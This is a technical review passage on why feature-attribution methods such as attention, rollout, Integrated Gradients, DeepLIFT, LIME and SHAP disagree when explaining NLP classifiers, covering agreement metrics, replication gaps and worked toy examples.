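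where reliability is a method's correlation with its own rerun. The formula holds for ordinary correlations and only roughly for tau, but it gives a sense of scale. If every pair had a true correlation of 0.22, the attribution methods had a reliability of 0.5 and rollout had a reliability of 1, the attribution methods would show a correlation of 0.11 with each other and 0.16 with rollout. These numbers are close to the published ones. They do not show that error caused the difference, since nobody measured the reliabilities and DeepLIFT involves no sampling either. But a gap of 0.06 is too small to rank rollout above the rest.

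Retraining is another source of variation. Neely and colleagues averaged over three trained copies of each model but compared methods only within a copy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a small experiment on the stability of attention in DistilBERT, in which each token's score was the average attention it received across all layers. Under fine-tuning, the order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs. If rollout is similarly stable, differences between training runs are unlikely to be the main reason it agrees so little with other methods, though neighbouring tokens are only a small share of the pairs used to compute tau.

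### Raw weights, rollout and flow

The experiment uses raw attention weights on the BiLSTM and rollout on DistilBERT, so its tables can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the attention-based method. Abnar and Zuidema's figures suggest that the choice between raw attention and rollout matters little here, since both correlated weakly with gradient scores on a DistilBERT sentiment model.

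Neely and colleagues also tried attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's alternative to rollout. Its tau with five attribution methods ranged from 0.02 to 0.24 across four datasets. They left out IMDb because flow takes too long to compute on long texts. Flow had shown an advantage on a verb-number task, but it did not agree strongly with the other methods on these classification tasks.

For sentence pairs, the BiLSTM computes attention separately for each sentence. The weights in each sentence add up to 1, so tokens in the shorter sentence get more weight on average, regardless of their importance. If a ranking pools both sentences, it partly reflects their lengths, which could lower attention's agreement with the other methods on MNLI, Quora and SNLI.

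### What Neely and colleagues conclude

Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a standard for evaluating these methods, rather than concluding that most of them are broken. They argue that anyone who accepted this standard would have to say that at most one method comes close to the ideal explanation of DistilBERT, and they doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. In one MNLI example, the model compares "But there are many more who still need our help" with "10,000 people still need our help". The methods highlight different tokens, with an average tau of 0.05, and it is not obvious which token should come first. A ranking has to put one word above another even when the two create a contradiction together.

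Methods can have a low tau even when their heat maps look similar. For one SST-2 sentence, the average tau across methods is 0.01, but almost every method marks "technically" as important, and a reader of the heat maps would probably say the methods roughly agree.

*Order in the Court* recommends that practitioners use diagnostic tests of explanation quality. The later paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, suggests trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. The earlier advice is better because, by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, a match with intuition measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so the later advice replaces one doubtful standard of faithfulness with another.

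### Summarisation models

Attention is not an outlier in news summarisation either. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) compared attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Grad-SHAP on two transformers, BART and PEGASUS. BART summarised 500 BBC articles from XSum in one sentence each, and PEGASUS wrote longer summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Aswani and Shetty combined each method's token scores into one score per sentence of the article and compared how the methods ranked the sentences.

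If any method is the outlier in this study, it is LIME. On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest Spearman correlation of any pair, 0.64. Attention and LIME had the lowest, 0.10, and LIME's correlation with Grad-SHAP was only 0.15. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, attention again had the highest correlations, 0.44 with Grad-SHAP and 0.38 with DeepLIFT, while the correlation between LIME and Grad-SHAP was 0.17.

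Spearman correlations are usually larger than Kendall's tau for the same rankings, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for DistilBERT. But Aswani and Shetty also report the share of sentence pairs that two methods order the same way. On XSum, the share is 0.75 for attention and DeepLIFT, and 0.54 for attention and LIME. If there are no ties, these shares correspond to taus of 0.50 and 0.08. Attention and DeepLIFT were also the closest pair of unrelated methods on DistilBERT, with a tau of 0.22.

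Combining scores into sentences may explain some of the higher agreement. A total or maximum over tokens tends to grow with the number of tokens, so long sentences can rank high under several methods just because they are long. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the study combined LIME's scores into sentences too.

Aswani and Shetty then tried to reduce the disagreement by splitting each article into groups of related sentences and explaining each group separately. Overlap between the methods' top-k sentences rose, and for attention and DeepLIFT on XSum it exceeded 0.85 at k = 4. However, much of this gain could come from the small size of the groups, since any two lists of four sentences from a group of five must share at least three. The rank correlations did not improve, and the Spearman correlation between attention and DeepLIFT on XSum fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

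### Larger language models

The result for rollout may not carry over from DistilBERT, BART and PEGASUS to today's chat models, which are larger and have many more layers. Chat models are also decoders, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) argues that multiplying attention through so many layers can spread the scores thinly over the whole text, making the important tokens hard to pick out.

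Several recent studies of larger models compare each method with one reference measure instead of with every other method. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used the effect of removing parts of the text as the reference. They hid random halves of the context and recorded how probable the model's original answer remained. They then evaluated each method by the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and the sums of its scores for the parts left visible. This extends the leave-one-out comparison to the removal of many parts at once.

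Attention scores averaged over all layers and heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer) predicted the effects poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. When the model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, for example, averaged attention gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, although one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances mentioned in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each. On new examples, the weighted attention scores predicted the effects about as well as methods that perform many removals for every text. They consistently outperformed gradient scores for Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

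Attention's agreement with other methods is therefore hard to describe with a single number in a large transformer, since it depends heavily on which heads are included and how they are weighted. The good result does not justify using the ordinary attention heat map, because it comes from coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained to match the effects of removal.

Other methods also agree only weakly. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with the effects of removing tokens on Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In a sample of ten responses, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests that most tokens score so low that their ranking is mostly noise.

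Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found a stronger link between attention and gradients in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. For each token, they averaged the attention it receives over all heads and output positions, weighted by the size of the vector that each head passes on. They compared this with a gradient-based measure of the token's influence on all the model's outputs. After they removed the effect of position in the text, the mean Spearman correlation over 85 documents was 0.64, compared with 0.53 without the weighting.

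This result is consistent with the weak correlations found elsewhere, because it concerns a token's average influence over a whole document rather than its influence on a single prediction. Some of the agreement also comes from the setup itself, much as in Jain and Wallace's averaging model.

More surprisingly, the two measures can agree even when they come from different models. Maiorca and colleagues also computed the gradient measure for Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism. It agreed with transformers' attention about as well as a transformer's gradient measure did. Some tokens are apparently important for almost any competent language model, so attention and gradients can agree even when the attention weights play no part in the computation that the gradients describe.

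## How the agreement score and the model change the result

Most of these comparisons reduce two lists of token scores to one number, usually Kendall's tau over all the tokens in a text. Tau weights every pair of tokens equally, and in a typical text most pairs contain no important word.

A film-review sentence of 19 tokens, the average length in SST, has 171 pairs of tokens. If only four tokens matter, 105 of those pairs include none of them. Two methods that rank those four highest, in the same order, and rank the other 15 at random have an expected tau of 66/171, or 0.39. For a review of 179 tokens with ten important ones, the same calculation gives 0.11. The attribution methods' average agreement on DistilBERT for IMDb was also 0.11, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether they agree on every word that matters. On the BiLSTM, the same methods reached 0.66 on the same reviews,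 even though the irrelevant words were still included.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate the problem with invented scores for a seven-word review:

| Token | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 |

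Both methods rank "great" first, which makes six concordant pairs. They rank the other six words in opposite orders, which makes 15 discordant pairs. Tau is therefore (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43, although the two heat maps would look almost identical.

Jukić and colleagues recommend using Pearson's r instead:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two methods' scores for token i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. In the example, r is 0.99.

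Pearson's r has the opposite weakness, because one large score can dominate it. For the six words other than "great", r is −1. Adding "great" raises r to 0.99, and no rearrangement of the six small scores would make it lower. If the token with the large score were a full stop or a marker token, r would still be 0.99, even though the methods agreed about none of the words.

Some measures fall between these two. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks components inside two Llama models, uses a weighted tau because plain tau is a poor choice when only the top of the ranking matters. Each item gets a weight of 1/(rank + 1) in each of the two rankings, with rank 0 at the top, and each pair of items counts in proportion to the sum of its four weights. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) avoids Spearman's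 rank correlation partly because the bottom ranks dominate it. It uses rank-biased overlap, which combines the overlap of the two lists at successive depths, and the researcher sets how much the top counts. *MCIR* (2026) reports disagreement over the full ranking and over the top-k items separately.

For the seven-word review, the four correlations come out as follows:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
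| Kendall's tau | −0.43 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | −0.25 |
| Weighted tau | −0.02 |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 |

Which of these is right depends on whether the difference between 0.01 and 0.06 is meaningful. If it is noise, r is the better summary. If both methods measure small effects accurately, they really disagree about six of the seven words.

### Pearson's r on real models

Jukić and colleagues then compared tau and r on the same two kinds of model that Neely and colleagues had used, a BiLSTM with attention and DistilBERT. Their four attribution methods were DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. They left out LIME because it was too slow to run on every test text. Besides SST and IMDB, they used SUBJ, where the model separates subjective from objective film snippets, and TREC, where it decides whether a question asks about a person or another kind of entity.

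Pearson's r was higher than tau for every pair of methods except DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on the BiLSTM, where both were 1. Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that tau had penalised trivial differences in rank. But r and tau have different scales, and r is usually the larger number even when small scores cause no trouble. For normally distributed scores, the two are linked by

r = sin(πτ/2)

so a tau of 0.35 corresponds to an r of 0.52. Attribution scores need not be normally distributed, but the formula gives a rough idea of how much of the increase comes from the change of scale. For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, it gives the following:

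| Dataset | BiLSTM: tau | Expected r | Reported r | DistilBERT: tau | Expected r | Reported r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SST | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| TREC | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| IMDB | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

On SUBJ and SST, the change of scale explains nearly all of the increase. The largest increase beyond what the change of scale explains is on IMDB, which has the longest texts and the most irrelevant words. This fits the case against tau, but a few very large scores dominating r could also produce it.

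Either way, an r between 0.20 and 0.27 is weak, so the choice of correlation does not account for the disagreement on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues also report similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations.

### Counting only the top tokens

A more direct way to ignore irrelevant words is to compare only the top-k tokens. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, propose a score called agreement@k. For each token w, they first calculate the share of the m methods that place it in their top k:

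r(w) = (number of methods with w in their top k) / m

Agreement@k is the average of r(w) over the tokens that at least one method selected. Since every method selects k tokens, the values of r(w) add up to k, and the formula reduces to

agreement@k = k / (number of different tokens selected)

For two methods, the score therefore runs from 0.5, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. The Rashomon example scores 0.57 at k = 4, which may sound like moderate agreement, but the two lists of four tokens have only one in common. It scores 1 at k = 1, where both methods choose "great", and at k = 7, where both lists contain the whole sentence.

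The score also depends on the length of the text. At k = 4, two unrelated rankings would have an average agreement of about 0.64 in a 10-token sentence, 0.56 in a 21-token sentence and 0.53 in a 40-token sentence. Kamp and colleagues call this the sentence length bias, and criticise earlier studies for reporting disagreement without examining the effect of k.

They tested six methods on a DistilBERT model for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have highlighted the words that explain each label. LIME and Partition SHAP, another approximation of the Shapley value, agreed best, especially at small k. Pairs that included input times gradient or Integrated Gradients agreed least. (Here "Integrated Gradients" means the averaged gradient alone, without the usual multiplication by the input.)

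To avoid a fixed k, Kamp and colleagues let each method's scores determine how many tokens to select. They keep a token if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and above the sentence's average. This peak-based rule selected 4.5 tokens per text on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while people had highlighted about four.

The rule raised agreement modestly. Compared with a fixed k of 4, which is close to the human average, the gain was 0.02 for input times gradient and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. Compared with k = 1, the gains were 0.10 and 0.01, and there was no gain compared with fixed values of k above 5. The gains may come partly from the longer lists, since two long lists overlap more by chance. The rule's main advantage is that it gives a sensible list length for each text when nobody has collected human annotations.

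Neely and colleagues had already considered top-k comparison but found it hard to choose k systematically across models and datasets. They also note that Krishna and colleagues, using several agreement measures, found widespread disagreement whether k was fixed or varied with text length.

### Different words in the same phrase

Two methods can select different tokens from the same part of a sentence. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) gives an example about shipyard workers in which no two methods select the same four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens are selected by at least one method. But most methods select at least one word from each of the phrases "are standing" and "are unloading".

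Attribution methods disagree partly because they prefer different kinds of words. On e-SNLI, punctuation marks made up about 10% of the top four tokens for input times gradient and for Integrated Gradients, both with and without multiplication by the input. The plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP showed no such preference. Kamp and colleagues compared the methods' choices of stopwords, punctuation and parts of speech, and 25 of 36 tests between the two groups showed a significant difference, while no test within either group did.

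All the methods explained the same model, so the preference for punctuation cannot come from the model alone. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods find roughly where the important information is but not the exact word. In Kancharla's comparison, only attention rollout favoured punctuation, but Integrated Gradients often selects it too on another task, which complicates that result.

Kamp and colleagues therefore split each text into short phrases and checked whether the methods selected the same phrases. This removed much of the disagreement over individual tokens. Agreement would have risen somewhat anyway, because the average text has 24.4 tokens but only 15.3 phrases, and chance overlap is higher with fewer units. But this effect is small. At k = 4, the average agreement between unrelated rankings would rise only from about 0.55 with 24 units to 0.58 with 15.

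Agreement on phrases is enough for a reader who wants to know which part of a sentence to look at, but not for a developer who needs to know whether the model reacted to "not" or to the adjective after it.

### Signed and unsigned scores

Attention weights are never negative, while many attribution methods give negative scores to words that count against the label. Suppose a model labels "slow but wonderful film" as positive:

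| Token | Attention weight | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.35 | −0.60 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| wonderful | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Attention ranks "slow" second. The attribution method gives "slow" the second-largest score by absolute value, but the score is negative, so ranking by signed scores puts it last, below "but", and tau is 0.33. If the attribution scores are ranked by absolute value instead, the two rankings are identical and tau is 1.

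Keeping the signs can also increase the agreement between two attribution methods. Suppose a text has ten positive and ten negative tokens, and two methods agree on every sign but on nothing else. Their expected tau is 100/190, or 0.53, compared with 0 for absolute values, because both methods rank every positive token above every negative one. Signs can therefore make attention look like an outlier both by lowering its agreement with the other methods and by raising their agreement with one another.

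Ranking by absolute value can also hide disagreement. If one method scores "slow" at 0.60 and another at −0.60, they contradict each other about the word's effect, but the ranking counts them as agreeing. A study should at least state whether it ranks by signed or absolute values. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, specifies that it ranks features by absolute attribution before calculating tau.

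Neither Neely and colleagues' paper nor the documentation of *Court of XAI*, the code they released with it, states whether they kept the signs of the attribution scores. The code calculates attributions with the software library Captum, whose example *IMDB TorchText Interpret* adds up the scores for each word and keeps the sign. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that Neely and colleagues used signed scores. The *Court of XAI* documentation lists weighted and top-k versions of tau, so a rerun with other agreement scores should be fairly easy.

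Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, treat the missing sign as a fault in attention itself. Their test removes or masks the token with the largest absolute score and checks whether the model's confidence in its label moves in the direction the score implies. A positive score implies that confidence should fall. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails the test whenever its top token was lowering the model's confidence. Across six tasks, including questions about images, raw attention did worst of the nine methods tested. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients, which restores a sign, greatly reduced the failures.

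This is a good argument against reading an attention heat map as a list of reasons for the label. It is weaker against reading the map as a ranking of how much each token mattered, because a token that lowers the model's confidence still matters.

### Training models to produce more agreement

Jukić and colleagues also changed the model instead of the score. They suspected that attribution methods disagree because each hidden state carries information about many words, the same entanglement that Jain and Wallace blamed for attention's weak correlations. To test this, they added one of two penalties during training.

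The first, conicity, is Mohankumar and colleagues' penalty for hidden states that point in similar directions. It is the average cosine similarity between each of the T hidden states and their mean h̄:

conicity = (1/T) Σ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

The other penalty, tying, is the average squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding eᵢ of the word at its position:

tying = (1/T) Σ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

The table shows the average tau and r over all six pairs of the four methods:

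| Model and dataset | Tau: no penalty | Conicity | Tying | r: no penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
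| DistilBERT, SST | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in every case and lowered F1 on the test sets by at most three points. Conicity had mixed results and sometimes lowered agreement, although the paper describes both penalties as beneficial.

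These averages include two pairs of closely related methods, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. On the BiLSTM, these pairs alone do not explain the largest gains. For TREC, the other four pairs had an average tau of about 0.14 without a penalty. Even if both related pairs had reached a perfect 1 with conicity, the other four would have had to average about 0.65 to produce the overall 0.77. On DistilBERT, the published averages do not show how much of the gain comes from the related pairs.

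The conicity penalty did not raise agreement for DistilBERT on SST and TREC, but it may have been too weak there to test the entanglement theory. The result would otherwise count against the theory, because this penalty targets the similarity of hidden states most directly. On those two datasets, Jukić and colleagues used 0.1, the weakest setting they tried, to stay within three F1 points of the original model. On SUBJ they used 5, and agreement rose clearly.

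A bigger problem is that the penalties can also simplify the model. If tying worked perfectly, each hidden state would equal its word's embedding, and the BiLSTM would become Jain and Wallace's averaging model, in which the LSTM plays no part. Words interact less in that model, so attribution methods have less reason to disagree. Agreement could therefore rise because the model became simpler, whether or not entanglement had made any method's attributions inaccurate.

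Jukić and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the same penalties make attention more faithful, and did not measure its faithfulness in these models. Because the penalties also increase agreement, they infer that unfaithful attention and disagreement among methods have a common cause. The experiment supports the more modest claim that how a model is trained strongly affects how well attribution methods agree on it. The result does not help someone who has to explain an existing model, because training with the penalties produces a different model that may use different evidence.

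### Less agreement on easy texts

Jukić and colleagues found that attribution methods agreed less on easy texts than on ambiguous ones. They called a text easy if the model classified it correctly after all five rounds of training, ambiguous if it did so after two or three, and hard if it never did. On SUBJ, the average r was 0.28 for easy texts, 0.48 for ambiguous ones and 0.40 for hard ones. On the other datasets, it was 0.24 to 0.34 for easy texts and 0.36 to 0.50 for ambiguous ones. They do not name the model behind these figures, but the figures fit DistilBERT's averages and are far below the BiLSTM's.

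Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods with little to measure. In support, they report that the model's internal representation of a text was less sensitive to changes in the embeddings when the model was more confident (a correlation of −0.39).

Their own results with tying cast some doubt on this explanation. Tying almost removed the link between confidence and sensitivity, so if the explanation were right, it should also have closed the gap in agreement between easy and ambiguous texts. Agreement rose for both, but the average gap barely changed, from 0.14 to 0.13.

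An accurate classifier gets most texts right throughout training, so a dataset's average agreement mainly reflects these easy texts. On SUBJ, the overall r for DistilBERT was 0.31, close to the 0.28 for easy texts. Two datasets can therefore differ in agreement just because one contains more texts that are hard for the model.

### Results that do not replicate

The two studies of BiLSTMs and DistilBERT overlap on SST and IMDb, so it is possible to compare their taus directly:

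| Pair and dataset | BiLSTM: Neely and colleagues | BiLSTM: Jukić and colleagues | DistilBERT: Neely and colleagues | DistilBERT: Jukić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, SST | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, IMDb | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, SST | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, IMDb | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
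| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, SST | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, IMDb | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The weak agreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT replicates well, but their strong agreement on the BiLSTM does not. On SST, the two methods order about 93 of every 100 token pairs the same way when tau is 0.87, and only about 68 when tau is 0.35.

Both studies used Captum and followed Jain and Wallace's design for the BiLSTM, but they differ in several other ways:

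| | Neely and colleagues | Jukić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | FastText | GloVe |
| Size of LSTM hidden state | 128 | 150 |
| Training | Up to 40 epochs, with early stopping | 5 epochs |
| Preparation of texts | Leaves out texts over 240 tokens | Removes punctuation, cuts texts at 200 tokens |
| Texts explained | 500 for each of 3 trained models | Whole test set for each of 5 trained models |
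| Baseline | Padding tokens | Not stated |
| Signed or absolute scores | Not stated | Not stated |

The choice of test texts can't explain the difference between the two studies' results. On SST, Neely and colleagues' tau had a standard deviation of about 0.10 over 1,500 explanations, so the sampling error of the mean is only about 0.003. The studies differ in other documented ways, but neither tested the effect of those differences.

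The two unstated settings, the baseline and the treatment of signs, are also plausible causes. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* warns that the quality of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the SHAP variants depends on the baseline. The treatment of signs could matter just as much. In the 20-token example, it alone changed tau by 0.53, about the size of the gap on SST. If one study kept the signs and the other did not, they could report very different taus for similar attributions.

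With a single baseline, Deep-SHAP should give the same scores as DeepLIFT. It does on Jukić and colleagues' BiLSTM, but on their DistilBERT the two methods have a tau of only 0.16 to 0.28. Either the baselines differed for DistilBERT, or the software's calculation is unstable for that model. In both cases, some of the measured disagreement comes from how the researchers ran the methods rather than from how the methods define importance.

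Kamp and colleagues found the highest agreement between two perturbation-based methods, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found that gradient-based methods agreed better with one another. Kamp and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about which of the two types of method better matches the words people highlight.

The failed replication weakens the evidence that attention is a clear outlier in BiLSTMs. On film reviews, the average tau from Neely and colleagues' tables is 0.66 among attribution methods, excluding closely related pairs, and 0.13 to 0.22 between those methods and attention. This contrast would have been much smaller if the attribution methods had agreed only as well as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients do in the later study, where tau is 0.28 to 0.35. Jain and Wallace's attention weights had a slightly higher tau of 0.37 to 0.40 with gradient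 scores on the same two datasets. These numbers don't show that attention agrees as well as the other methods do, because they come from separately trained models and Jukić and colleagues did not include attention in their comparison. The failed replication doesn't affect Jain and Wallace's own control, which compared gradient and leave-one-out scores within the same models.

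## Why attribution methods give different answers about the same prediction

Unstated settings and approximation errors explain only some of the disagreement. Two attribution methods can rank the same words in opposite orders even when both calculations are exact.

Take a sentiment model that responds to only three words: "superb", "brilliant" and "funny". Each variable is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent, and the model's score for "positive" is

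f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃

"Superb" (x₁) and "brilliant" (x₂) are redundant because either one adds 1 to the score and both together still add only 1. "Funny" (x₃) always adds 0.4. A review with all three words scores 1.4, and the baseline, a text with none of them, scores 0. Gradient-based methods also need values between 0 and 1, so each variable can shrink gradually from 1 to 0, like a word's embedding.

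| Method | superb | brilliant | funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The gradient is zero for the two praise words because x₁ + x₂ is 2, and a small change to either input leaves the sum above the cap of 1. Input times gradient gives the same values as the gradient because every input is 1. Leave-one-out also gives zero, because removing "superb" leaves "brilliant", which is enough for the full point.

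The Shapley value of "superb" is 0.5, the average of the 1 it contributes when added before "brilliant" and the 0 it contributes when added after. Integrated Gradients also gives it 0.5. The method raises all three variables together from 0 to 1, and the slope for "superb" is 1 until the variables reach 0.5, where x₁ + x₂ hits the cap, and 0 after that.

"Funny" is therefore the most important word by two methods and the least important by the other two, yet all four are correct by their own definitions. Deleting "superb" would leave the score unchanged, and the two praise words together contribute 1 of the 1.4 points. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe a similar pair and criticize leave-one-out for giving both members zero, because both matter. Their criticism is fair if a reader takes zero to mean that the model ignored the word,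 but not if the reader wants to know whether the prediction would stay the same without it.

### The reference decides the verdict on attention

Suppose the model also has attention weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for the three words. All the lists contain a tie between "superb" and "brilliant", so the comparison needs tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T_A)(P − T_B))

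P is the number of pairs, and T_A and T_B are the numbers of tied pairs in the two lists. The three words form three pairs, one of which is tied in both lists. When the attention weights are compared with the gradient or leave-one-out scores, the other two pairs are discordant and tau-b is −2/√(2 × 2), or −1, the lowest possible value. When the same weights are compared with the Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, both pairs are concordant and tau-b is +1, the highest possible value.

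Jain and Wallace's control would not have revealed the problem, because gradient and leave-one-out scores agree perfectly here. They found that these two measures agreed with each other but not with attention, which could happen if attention spread its weight over redundant evidence that both measures score near zero. Long film reviews often repeat their verdict, so this may have happened to some extent, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. On the BiLSTM, Neely and colleagues found that attention also correlated weakly with Integrated Gradients and two Shapley-style methods, which give credit to redundant words.

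### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that are built into attribution methods, often without the user's knowledge. The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The reference is the input that the method compares with the real one. Path methods need a route between the two, and perturbation methods need a distribution of altered inputs. Methods that pass a quantity back through the network need a conservation rule, which determines what they distribute and how.

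Changing any one of these choices can change the scores for the three-word review:

| Choice | One setting | Scores | Another setting | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function (Shapley) | Absent words count as 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | Absent words take random values from other reviews | 0.125, 0.125, 0.2 |
| Reference (Integrated Gradients) | All variables at 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | All variables at 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
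| Path (averaged gradients) | Raise all words together | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | Raise "superb" first, then "brilliant", then "funny" | 1, 0, 0.4 |
| Perturbation distribution (LIME) | All masks count equally | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | Each missing word cuts a mask's weight to a ninth | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Conservation rule | DeepLIFT | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0, 0, 0.4 |

The random values in the value-function row assume that each word occurs independently in half of all reviews. Removing "superb" then often doesn't lower the model's output, because a random review often contains one of the two praise words. The effect is smaller when the words are rarer, and "funny" ranks first only if each word occurs in more than a fifth of reviews.

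In the reference row, the new baseline already has x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the praise words have reached the cap before the path begins and receive zero attribution. Sarpong and Commey give a shorter example, f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each feature from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ from the baseline (1, 0).

The stepwise path credits whichever praise word comes first. Averaging over all possible orders returns each word's credit to 0.5, which is the Shapley value.

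For LIME, let each missing word multiply a sample's weight by r. The coefficient of "superb" is then the weighted share of samples in which "brilliant" is missing:

r / (1 + r)

With r = 1, LIME weights every mask equally and the coefficient is 0.5. As r falls, LIME gives more weight to texts close to the full review, where "brilliant" is nearly always present, and the coefficient moves towards 0. The coefficient of "funny" stays at 0.4, so when r drops below 2/3, LIME switches from the Shapley ranking to the leave-one-out ranking.

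The conservation rule matters because layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself, while DeepLIFT divides up the output's change from the baseline. Suppose the network computes the capped part as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. For the full review, the ReLU unit outputs 0, so the basic propagation rule assigns the whole point to the constant 1 and none to the praise words. The unit outputs 1 at the baseline, so its fall to 0 raises the score by 1. DeepLIFT divides that point equally between the two praise words that caused the fall.

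Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. This is slightly overstated, because once a user has a definite purpose, such as finding out whether a label depends on a person's name, only some settings fit it. Some disagreements are also errors. For example, Deep-SHAP and DeepLIFT should give identical scores when they use the same single baseline, so any difference between them comes from the calculation.

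### One method against itself

Such settings also have an effect beyond small invented models. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested one method on a model that detects floods in satellite radar images. The method alters one region of an image at a time and measures how the predicted probabilities change. They varied the size, shape and overlap of the regions and tried five ways of filling them, including the lowest value in the image channel, a patch from elsewhere and the original pixels shuffled.

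The resulting maps were sometimes ambiguous or even contradictory, although the model and the basic method stayed the same. This is partly because a replacement value can carry meaning. Calm water looks dark in radar images, so a flood detector may treat a region filled with the lowest value as water rather than as missing information. Language models have a similar problem, since deleting a word leaves an odd sentence and an unknown-word token may itself be a signal.

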